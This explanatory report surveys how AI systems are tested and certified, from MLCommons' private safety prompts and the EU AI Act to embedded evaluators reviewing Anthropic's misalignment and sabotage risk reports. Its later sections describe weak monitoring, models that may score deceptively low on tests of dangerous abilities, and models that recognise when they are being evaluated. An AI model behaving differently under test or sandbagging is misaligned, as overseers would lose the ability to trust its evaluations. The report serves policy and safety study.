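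The president, Peter Mattson, is a Google engineer. He co-chairs the working group behind AILuminate with Joaquin Vanschoren, an academic at Eindhoven University of Technology, according to MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability*. The group decides the benchmark's design by consensus, including which hazards to test. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon among the organisations whose staff have taken part, along with many universities and SaferAI, a non-profit.

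Some of this is unavoidable, since many of the people who know how chatbots fail work for the companies that build them. The benchmark also has a public partner, the AI Verify Foundation, which helped develop it and belongs to IMDA, a Singapore government agency.

The first grades do not appear biased towards the companies that employ board members. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's two Llama models earned Good, while both models from Anthropic, which has nobody on the board, earned Very Good. But one round of 15 systems is weak evidence, and bias could enter earlier, when a committee decides what counts as a hazard or how strict the graders should be.

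Companies also influence which systems appear. Sponsors could choose to have theirs included in the first round. Others can stay out. With the French results, MLCommons names three systems, one each from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, whose makers either prohibit benchmarking or asked it to omit the results. NVIDIA has an employee on the board, and the AILuminate paper's lead author works there. Because the list is published, a buyer can see that a missing grade was the maker's choice. NIST's tests are voluntary too, so a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to enter.

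### How MLCommons protects the prompts

NIST's images never have to leave NIST. MLCommons can also keep its prompts private when a model's weights are public, by running the model on its own computers. But the makers of many leading chatbots keep the weights secret and sell access over the internet. To test one of these chatbots, MLCommons has to send the prompts to the company's servers, where the company could record all 12,000. The company might also recognise the test, because few ordinary customers send thousands of requests about crimes and weapons in quick succession.

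Ghosh and colleagues list this risk in an appendix of ways their benchmark could fail, with possible remedies for each and a record of whether MLCommons had adopted them. MLCommons had barred suppliers from selling the same prompts to anyone else and had kept the graders private. It had not searched the web for copies of its prompts or limited how many times a developer could be evaluated. The appendix identifies the people who confirmed the entries only as "Peter and Kurt", apparently two of the paper's own authors, so this part of the programme is a self-assessment.

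NIST holds its hidden test items itself, while MLCommons relies on rules. A company that advertises a grade must run the same model, instructions and safety features that MLCommons tested. It may not use techniques that raise the score without making the system correspondingly safer. MLCommons checks compliance through technical measures and periodic declarations from developers, and a breach, even an accidental one, can lead to a permanent ban. It enforces its rules mainly through its trademark, since a banned company cannot advertise a grade.

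It also holds reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set. If a chatbot did much worse on these than on the old prompts, that would suggest the old prompts had leaked.

### The gap between practice and official scores

A developer can practise by running the full practice set on its own computers with an open-source grader, or by taking an online practice test that uses MLCommons' private graders. According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, the online test uses a random half of the full prompt set and is "a very close approximation to the official test".

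Comparing a developer's practice and official scores would show whether it had tuned its chatbot to the practice prompts. Each set has 12,000 prompts, so if a chatbot violates the standard 2 per cent of the time, chance alone would rarely separate the two scores by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

Outsiders cannot make this comparison because MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit anyone from publishing practice results. The ban has a good purpose, since a company could otherwise advertise a score from prompts it had trained on. But MLCommons could publish the gaps itself, which would be the simplest way to show that the secrecy works.

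When it released new grades in May 2025, MLCommons (2025) gave assurances that none of the models had advance knowledge of the prompts or access to the grader. This is harder to guarantee for a company's later models if its servers received the prompts during an earlier test. The online practice test also gives developers the private graders' judgements, though not the graders themselves. If it reports a verdict on each answer, a determined developer could collect enough verdicts to train an imitation of the graders.

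The most detailed published criticism came from within the programme. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the developers of the first trial version in 2024 identified problems that could give users "a false sense of safety". More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on version 1.0 to solve them, and recorded further problems whether or not they had a remedy. MLCommons deserves credit for finding and publishing its own faults. Its results pages also warn that a good grade means only that the tests found no critical weakness.

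### Whether a public body or an industry body should hold the items

NIST sells no face recognition software and charges nothing for the test, so it gains nothing when a particular company does well. That makes it easier to believe a finding that reflects badly on most vendors, like the one in 2019. An industry consortium could have published the same study, but only if its members had agreed to pay for it and accept the result.

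However, a public body depends on politicians for its budget. During the 2025 US government shutdown, NIST's page for the programme carried a notice that the lapse in funding had stopped updates to most of its website. Biometric Update also reported that NIST had paused its face and iris tests for a system upgrade. A benchmark with several corporate sponsors is less exposed to a single budget dispute, though it would struggle if those sponsors lost interest.

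MLCommons has the advantage of working with people who build chatbots. With their help, it went from a trial version to version 1.0 within about a year, then added a second language and a draft jailbreak test. This speed matters because a model can be out of date in months, but the same version of the main safety test was still in use a year and a half later.

The consortium's plans would bring it closer still. In February MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. Developers would be able to run private benchmarks before release, using practice tests to guide tuning and official tests to verify the result. A risk label would then summarise the outcome for non-specialist buyers.

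Private tests become less useful when developers practice against them frequently, so the service would need either a steady supply of new prompts or a limit like NIST's. If developers pay for it, MLCommons would also be under contract to the companies it grades. A buyer who sees a label on a chatbot might assume that an outsider with no stake in the result had approved it.

Dividing the work could combine the strengths of both. Industry experts could write the practice prompts and the rules for judging answers, and a public body could write or buy the official prompts, hold them and run the test. The AI Verify Foundation's part in AILuminate shows that governments and companies can work together on such a benchmark, but MLCommons owns all the prompts.

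Moving the prompts to a public body would not stop them leaking through company servers. If NIST tested a commercial chatbot over the internet, the developer could record its prompts as easily as MLCommons'. Face recognition developers can send NIST their software because it is small enough to run elsewhere. A leading chatbot needs a great deal of computing power, and its weights are among its maker's most valuable secrets. A public body would need either computers on which it could run such models without the developer seeing the prompts, or enough new prompts to use each one only once.

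## The EU AI Act: self-assessment for most high-risk systems, outside assessment for a few

NIST and MLCommons measure AI systems but cannot keep bad ones off the market, as the European Union can. The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and lets most systems go on sale without an assessment. High-risk systems fall in between, and their providers (the Act's word for makers) must show before sale that the systems meet a list of requirements. This is called a conformity assessment. For most high-risk systems the provider does this alone, which is a form of self-certification.

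### How a system gets its procedure

An AI system is high-risk if it serves one of the purposes in the Act's Annex III, which include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, for which existing EU law requires an outside assessment. Jacobs, Kuch and two colleagues at Germany's accreditation body, which checks the competence of assessors, mapped the assessment procedures for these systems in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026).

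| Kind of system | Who checks it before sale | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III purposes other than biometrics, such as hiring | The provider, under Annex VI | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, such as searching a crowd for a face | A notified body, under Annex VII, or the provider if it fully applies official standards | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the existing product law names | 2 August 2028 |

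The Act leaves cars and aircraft to their own laws, so the EU's type-approval rules govern driverless vehicles. In July 2026 the EU moved machinery into the same group.

Providers also help decide whether the rules apply to them. A system with an Annex III purpose is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider makes that judgement, documents it and registers the system in an EU database. Tesla similarly judged for itself that some US federal standards did not apply to the Cybercab.

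### A hiring tool, checked by its maker

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications and recommends whom to interview. It has to use Annex VI, called internal control. Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024), an unofficial copy of the law, sets out three checks for the provider:

1. It verifies that its quality management system, the processes by which it designs, tests and corrects its products, complies with the Act.
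2. It examines its own technical documentation to assess whether the software meets the requirements, which cover risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.
3. It verifies that its development process and its plan for monitoring the software after sale match the documentation.

The company then signs a declaration of conformity and can start selling. No outsider sees the evidence unless an authority asks for it.

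Suppose the company aimed to recommend at least 90 per cent of qualified applicants, and its tests show 92 per cent. Nine in ten qualified applicants have unbroken careers, and the software recommends 94 per cent of them, but it recommends only 74 per cent of those who took time out. The average hides this shortfall, much as it did in NIST's face recognition results. The Act requires providers to examine their data for bias, so a careful company would probably notice. If a careless company missed the problem, nobody else would check the software before it went on sale.

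### A stadium camera, checked by a notified body

Now suppose another company sells software that compares the faces of arriving football fans with photographs of people banned from the stadium. This is remote biometric identification. Passport gates and other one-to-one checks are outside the category. Under Annex VII the assessment goes as follows:

1. The provider applies to a notified body, which assesses its quality management system.
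2. The notified body examines the technical documentation and can obtain the training and test data. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it carries out its own. As a last resort it can ask for access to the trained model.
3. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate. If the fault lies in the training data, the provider must retrain the system before it applies again.
4. After that, the notified body audits the quality management system periodically and may test the AI system again.

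An assessor could ask the stadium company for its error rates by age, sex and skin colour, and measure them itself if the answer was inadequate, but no outside assessor does this for the hiring tool.

Jacobs and colleagues particularly emphasise the continuing audits, which have no equivalent in Annex VI. A system that keeps learning can get worse after approval, and a one-time inspection reveals little about a model whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. How the company responds to surprises therefore matters, and an assessor can judge that only over time.

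The notified body is still a private firm that the provider pays, and legal scholars have criticised the Act for this.

### Medical devices and other products

EU law on medical devices usually requires a notified body to assess software that looks for tumours in scans. The AI Act adds its requirements to that existing assessment to avoid a second one.

This originally left a gap, because many product procedures do not include an audit of the quality management system and the Act did not add one. The Commission's first proposal for amending the Act would have added the audit but dropped the clauses on testing the AI system itself. Jacobs and colleagues argued that assessors need both. The final text requires the audit, keeps the clauses on testing and adds surveillance after sale.

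Another gap is that the Act's high-risk requirements do not cover AI in most custom-made medical devices, even risky ones. AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the product needs outside assessment, and the law on medical devices exempts most custom-made devices from it. Jacobs and colleagues point out that the gap includes custom-made diagnostic software whose errors could kill. Their employer works in a field that would gain from more outside assessment, but anyone can verify the gap by reading the two laws together. The July amendments did not close it.

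### Why the standards decide what self-assessment is worth

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not define that level for a hiring tool. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write them at the European Commission's request. The Commission then reviews each standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, lists it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Listing makes it a harmonised standard.

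A provider that follows a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities must assume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Providers may ignore the standards, but then they must demonstrate compliance in some other way.

Whether the hiring tool passes could depend on how the standard is written. One standard might tell the company to choose a measure of accuracy, set a target and record the result. The tool would pass, with 92 per cent against a target of 90. Another might require separate results for every large group of applicants, with none more than five points below the average. The tool would fail, because one group's result of 74 per cent is 18 points below the average of 92. The company would go through the same three checks in both cases. A self-assessment against the looser standard would show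 little more than that the paperwork is in order. Under the stricter one, anyone with the test data could check the company's declaration.

Whether a company applies standards also determines who checks its system. The stadium company can assess its own system instead of using a notified body if it fully applies harmonised standards, or common specifications, which the Commission can write where standards are missing. Some product laws give manufacturers a similar choice. A manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps that choice only if it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI.

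### Late standards and a later deadline

CEN and CENELEC were due to finish the standards by April 2025, but the Commission later extended the deadline to August 2026, according to the Council of the EU. To save time, they decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on a draft that did well in its public consultation. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the consultation would go into the next version. A first edition could therefore take effect with faults that reviewers had already reported.

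EN 18286, on quality management systems, was the first standard published. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it took effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision. The standard helps the hiring company with the first of its three checks. It covers how a company organises its work and sets no level of accuracy.

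The cybersecurity standard was still a draft in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as its publication date. Until this standard and the others are ready, or the Commission writes common specifications, the stadium company cannot fully apply the standards and has to use a notified body.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. The stated reasons are that the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities the Act depends on.

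If a provider has sold even one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling that type without assessment until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could stay on the market unassessed for years. Providers of systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and to avoid major redesigns, including ones that would make a system safer.

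### The shortage of notified bodies

A national authority must designate each notified body. Member states had until August 2025 to name that authority and a market surveillance authority, which polices products already on sale. By 17 June 2026, nine had named both, 12 had done so only in part and six had named neither, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu (2026). Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected designations to begin only in early 2027.

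The European Union's amending regulation temporarily lets notified bodies that already assess products assess AI as well, if their earlier designation covered certain requirements on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the preamble, the temporary power lasts 18 months, which would end it about six months before the product duties begin.

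Assessment firms are selling services in the meantime. The British Standards Institution (BSI), which writes standards and also certifies products, launched three AI schemes on 14 October 2026. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes them:

- An assessment of high-risk biometric systems that follows Annex VII.
- A performance test for finished applications built on language models, such as chatbots, which can cover correctness and toxicity.
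- A review of how well a company manages the risks of one AI product, which leads to a certificate and BSI's "Mark of Trust".

The biometric scheme is a pilot because no authority has yet designated BSI under the Act, a step that would give it legal authority. The stadium company could use the scheme to prepare but would still need the formal assessment afterwards. DEKRA, a German testing company, announced in March that the Dutch accreditation council had accredited it for the same kinds of system. Accreditation confirms that a firm is competent, but DEKRA had not announced a designation either.

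A hospital or an employer that sees a certificate may not know the difference. The other two BSI schemes are voluntary and do not replace any assessment the Act requires. They could still be useful, since a hiring company that paid for an independent test might learn about its 74 per cent before it came up in an applicant's legal claim.

### What the Act says about testing

Providers must test a high-risk system before sale, against measures and thresholds fixed in advance to suit its purpose. The provider chooses the thresholds unless a standard supplies them. Providers must also make the system accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose throughout its life, and state its accuracy in the instructions for use.

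The Act provides neither a shared test suite for high-risk systems nor private tests. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and to designate testing facilities that support the authorities. A notified body running its own tests, or an authority investigating a system on sale, could keep the test data secret but is not required to. An approval authority testing a car under Regulation 157 has much the same freedom, but it can start from a published list of scenarios.

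Under the Act, a regulatory sandbox is a period of supervised development, not a shared test environment. A company builds and tests its system under a plan agreed with an authority. Every member state must have access to at least one sandbox by 2 August 2027. The plan can include trials in real conditions, and the July amendments let countries allow such trials for products under sector laws, such as vehicles. A sandbox can help the company find faults, but because the company helps write the plan and knows the tests in advance, the results are weak evidence that the system can handle unexpected situations.

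Once a system is on sale, authorities can demand its documentation and training data, and can obtain the source code if other tests and audits leave doubts. The AI Office, a unit of the Commission, is the sole supervisor of most systems built on a general-purpose AI model from the same provider. Its inspectors can enter company premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order a company to give access to its system. A company that refuses faces daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover.

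If a system supervised by the AI Office needs an outside assessment before sale, the Commission is responsible for the assessment and has a notified body carry it out on its behalf. This is still delegated certification, but unlike Boeing's authorised representatives, who worked for Boeing, the notified body does not work for the provider, although the provider pays it directly.

### Why legislators chose self-assessment

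According to the Act's preamble, Europe's professional certifiers have experience with the safety of physical products, but systems such as software that ranks job applicants pose different risks. Legislators therefore limited outside assessment of Annex III systems to biometrics, at least for an initial phase. The Commission can later extend Annex VII's outside assessment to the other purposes, but it must consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*.

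Cost was also a concern. Under EU product law, legislators should choose the least burdensome procedure that suits the risk, and with outside assessment a small company would have to pay for an assessor as well as for its own compliance work.

The events of 2026 support the argument about capacity. More than a year before the duties begin, two of the best-known firms had not yet announced their designation as notified bodies, even though only a few kinds of system need outside assessment. If every hiring and credit-scoring tool had needed it, most would have had to wait, or the EU would have had to postpone the rules for longer. But assessors are unlikely to train staff for work the law does not require, so the choice of self-assessment for most systems may have contributed to the shortage.

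Critics object to providers judging their own products. Internal control also happens only once, with no outside assessor to follow up. National authorities are supposed to catch what it misses, but many countries had yet to name theirs in June. The Act still demands more than a US carmaker's self-certification, because the provider must keep a documented case for compliance ready for inspection. How much this deters careless providers depends on how often authorities ask to see it.

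### Whether a benchmark can reassure a regulator

Some researchers dispute an assumption behind both procedures, that a test before sale can show that an AI system is safe. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, compare AI with cars and drugs. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h will protect them at lower speeds, because force equals mass times acceleration and a slower crash involves less deceleration. In a drug trial, researchers know from pharmacology which differences between patients matter, such as body weight. In both cases, a causal theory links the test to untested situations.

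Deep learning, the method behind modern AI, has no such theory. A model can exploit any helpful pattern in its training data, including accidental ones. Stanovsky and colleagues cite models that answered "yes" to any question containing "Do you see a", and models that treated any text with the word "cat" as contradicting the statement they compared it with.

Stanovsky and colleagues give the example of a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests from children. Suppose a regulator writes a benchmark in which every dangerous request happens to contain the word "help" and no safe one does. A toy that refuses only when it hears "help" would get a perfect score, but it would still give instructions to a child who asked for a bomb without using the word. They conclude that no benchmark of any size can currently show how a model will behave in future.

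This goes too far. The toy passes only because its test is poor. A random sample of the situations a system will meet can measure its failure rate without any theory. If three in ten real dangerous requests do not contain "help", the toy would wrongly answer about 60 of 200 drawn at random for a private test. The regulator would then know that the toy was unsafe without knowing why.

Their objection is much stronger when situations change after the test, or when people search for weaknesses. Children will ask things that were not in any test sample, and a determined user can keep rewording a request until one version works, as PRISM Eval did with chatbots.

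Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, accept much of the criticism but think that statistics can help. They credit *Beyond Benchmarks*, which Perl co-wrote, with the finding that leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests in 5 to 20 per cent of cases after minor formatting changes. That is a good reason to distrust a single score, but a tester can measure this instability by asking each question in several forms.

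Their main complaint is that the AI Act never says how much risk is acceptable. Aviation does, since a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. They propose that a public authority set a maximum failure rate and define the conditions it applies to. A statistical tool called RoMA would then check the system from outside:

1. It makes many slightly altered copies of an input, such as a camera image.
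2. For each copy, it records how confident the system is in its most favoured wrong answer.
3. It fits a bell curve to those figures and calculates how often a wrong answer would cross a set limit.

RoMA's estimates were within 1 per cent of the true figure on networks of about 300 neurons, which are small enough for an exact calculation. RoMA took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

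Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bell curve does not always fit and that RoMA does not measure deliberate attacks. For very rare failures, the estimate also depends on the far end of a fitted curve, where little data exists to check it. The estimate covers only small changes to known inputs, so a braking system could score well on altered pictures of ordinary traffic and still fail at a road blocked by trucks, the kind of change that lowered scores most in Fail2Drive.

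A numerical limit would not remove the need for judgement either. Levy and Perl note that no airliner has crashed because of a failure in software certified under aviation's main software standard. The crashes involving MCAS do not contradict this, because the software did what Boeing had specified, and that specification rested on a mistaken assumption about pilots.

Stanovsky and colleagues would instead require a person to approve the decisions of any high-risk deep learning system, and require makers of lower-risk products to tell users how those products can fail. The Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so an employer could have a recruiter read the applications that the hiring tool rejects. But when a driverless car has to brake within a second or two because another vehicle cuts in front of it, there is no time for a person to approve the decision.

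## Frontier AI models: company frameworks, hired evaluators and state audits

An assessor can test how well a stadium camera does its one job, but frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, have many uses. The same model may write software, answer medical questions and handle small tasks for a business. The harms that worry regulators most are rare and very large, such as help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. Developers don't need approval from any American authority before releasing such a model. In 2026 companies, the White House and several states added outside checks, most of which start from rules the companies wrote themselves.

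### Company safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a company's published plan for dealing with catastrophic risks from its AI models. It usually names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, sets a threshold for each, and describes the safeguards the company intends to have in place when a model crosses one. Twelve companies published frameworks after an international summit on AI in Seoul in 2024. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed all twelve against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. They did so because new laws increasingly treat the frameworks as a way to hold companies to account, and it was unclear what the frameworks commit companies to do.

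Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has one of the best-known frameworks, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls the third version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because the company can change it at any time. Anthropic still promises to publish a risk report every three to six months, keep a roadmap of planned safety work, and give senior executives, the board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust a veto over major advances in capability.

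The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised Anthropic for dropping its commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He also listed costly decisions the company had made for safety, such as withholding its Mythos models from general release for about four months in 2026 while it built safeguards against their use in hacking.

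Both men have a point. A threshold written for last year's models may make little sense for this year's, and a company that could never revise one would end up following bad rules. But outsiders cannot rely on a rule that a company may rewrite once it starts to constrain the company. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes updated thresholds for two of the most serious risks, automated AI research and novel biological or chemical weapons. The new thresholds may be better than the old ones, but this is still self-regulation, because the company that has to stay below them chose them.

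### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 several AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. His administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

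The companies will therefore choose their auditors before the minimum standards are settled. That may do little harm in the first month, but an auditor who has already agreed a scope and a fee with a company is in a weak position to ask for more once the standards are set. The accord is voluntary, so it is still self-regulation, with outside checks that the companies pay for.

### Evaluators inside the companies

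Anthropic went further in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for six staff from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests how capable and how dangerous frontier models are. The company compared these staff to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside large banks. METR will publish its findings, which Anthropic cannot veto, although it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Its evaluators other than METR get less access and less freedom to publish.

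OpenAI made similar agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) states that each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but that OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These terms are a real improvement. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August report, the company still had the right to stop publication, though it did not use it. The comparison with bank examiners is limited, however, because METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank cannot send its examiners away.

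METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but companies give it free access to their models and computing credits, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but evaluators still depend on companies for access. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan described what people in the field tell her: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." In 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking companies to admit several groups at once, with the same access as their own safety staff and full editorial control. A company that did so would find it harder to quietly drop a group whose report it disliked.

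### What the states require

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

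Neither law sets a level of safety that a model must reach, so neither is self-certification of the kind used in American car law. Tesla has to declare that the Cybercab meets standards written by the government, whereas SB 53 requires developers to publish their own standards. Both laws make previously voluntary self-regulation mandatory and visible.

In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a law that requires each large developer to have an independent auditor check every year, starting in 2028, whether it has followed its safety plan. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the law.

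The value of an audit against a company's own plan depends on the plan. Suppose one company promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons before any employee uses it, and skips the test once. Another promises to test "where appropriate" and tests one model in five. The first company fails its audit and the second passes, although the first was more careful. Such audits therefore give companies a reason to promise less. California's registry and Illinois's auditors cannot correct this. Only a requirement set outside the company would.

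The Illinois law also sets few requirements for who may do the work. According to an article in The Korea Times by James and Chase Malackowski, who founded a company that sells AI assurance, auditors must comply with generally accepted auditing standards, demonstrate competence and share no financial interest with the developer. The law creates no licence for auditors and no board to discipline them. The Malackowskis write that accounting firms know how to check a company against its own plan but lack experience with frontier models, while specialist evaluators have the opposite problem. Their own company would benefit from a new profession of AI auditors, but the gap they describe is consistent with the law's short list of requirements.

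They also think the law rules out evaluators that have research relationships with developers. That probably reads too much into the law, since a research relationship is not always a financial one. METR takes no fee, but somebody will have to decide before 2028 whether free computing credits amount to a shared financial interest.

California has begun to establish a profession of AI evaluators. Two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2026 set standards for independent verification organisations, which would employ evaluators, and create a registry of evaluators. Neither law by itself places a verifier in a company. Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether the state should require embedded evaluators at the most advanced companies, and whether it should define an adequate audit.

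| Arrangement | Who sets the requirements | Who checks | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | The company | The company | Self-regulation |
| White House accord | The company, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow | Auditors the company hires | Self-regulation with a purchased check |
| Embedded evaluators | The company and the evaluator agree the scope | The evaluator | Self-regulation with an invited check |
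| California's and New York's disclosure laws | The company, which must publish them | The state, mostly after something goes wrong | Self-regulation with a legal duty to publish |
| Illinois's audits from 2028 | The company | An independent auditor, every year | Compulsory outside audit of self-regulation |
| California's 2026 laws | The state, but for verifiers, not models | Nobody yet | Groundwork for certification |

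None of the six is certification, because none involves an independent body examining a model against requirements set by someone other than its maker.

### What METR found in Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 report is structured like a safety case. Its longest argument concerns misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic defends eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several other forms of misalignment. The report concludes that the risk is low. One section contains Claude's review of the assessment, which is not independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

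METR published its verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit than Anthropic did to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

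They had also read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version could not have discovered this, although they could have questioned the argument.

Why a model is judged safe matters as much as the verdict. If it is safe because it is well aligned, its successor may be safe too, but if it is safe because it is not very capable, the verdict gives no reassurance about a more capable successor. Capability is growing quickly. After studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff over about 11 weeks, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating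 AI development amid slowdown calls*.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked from Anthropic's document alone and ran no tests of their own. An expert reading was still enough to show that the company's conclusion was true but weakly supported. The FAA's staff could have given the same kind of reading to Boeing's assumption that pilots would react within four seconds.

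A more thorough review, with access to non-public data, followed in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines the risk that AI speeds up AI research beyond anyone's control. METR again agreed that the danger of a catastrophe was low, but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold in July. Outside reviewers are there to raise such disagreements when a company both sets a threshold and decides whether its product has reached it.

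METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which important evidence it had to leave out. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's. This is an improvement because METR does not sell the models, but readers still cannot check much of the evidence themselves.

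Anthropic has also changed its documents while METR was reviewing them. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, because Anthropic had sent a revised version three weeks after the first. In May, METR (2026) found that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, then published an updated review that accounted for planned changes. Publishing both versions lets outsiders see what the criticism changed, which is rare in industries that certify their own work.

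### Private tests of a frontier model

An evaluator can write its own tasks and keep them private so that they never enter a model's training text. Private tasks work for frontier models as they do for cars, until the evaluator has to run them.

METR lists 15 model evaluation reports published between March 2023 and September 2026, 12 of which it produced in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models with publicly downloadable weights from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. When a developer keeps a model on its own servers, an evaluator needs the developer's consent to test it before release, and each task the evaluator sends passes through the developer's computers, as AILuminate's prompts do.

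Employee-like access could reduce this problem, because an evaluator inside the company may be able to check what happened to its tasks. But evaluators who work alongside the company's engineers for months will find it hard to keep every task secret.

Many of these tests measure dangerous abilities, such as finding flaws in banking software, so a developer benefits if its model scores low, whereas a carmaker wants its car to score high on a driving test. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the evaluator gave it too little time, the wrong tools or poor instructions. Keeping the tasks secret doesn't prevent misleadingly low scores, because a model can do badly on tasks nobody has seen in advance. An evaluator can establish that a model has a dangerous ability by watching it succeed, but a failure is much weaker evidence that the ability is missing.

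In nine other industries, public bodies were most involved where the information was sensitive, the risks uncertain and the potential harm to outsiders large. Stein and colleagues, who studied these industries, therefore recommend that governments run the most safety-critical AI tests themselves, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private auditors under public oversight could check governance and security and run tests that need only the model's answers. The researchers estimate that a large jurisdiction may need hundreds of staff for this work.

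### Models that recognise a test

A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect emissions tests. The model can learn this because its training text contains many descriptions of tests and because invented situations tend to look tidier than real ones.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They asked models, now several generations old, whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 data sets came from a test or from real use. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, it would rate the test transcript as more test-like about 83 times in 100. The human baseline was 0.92.

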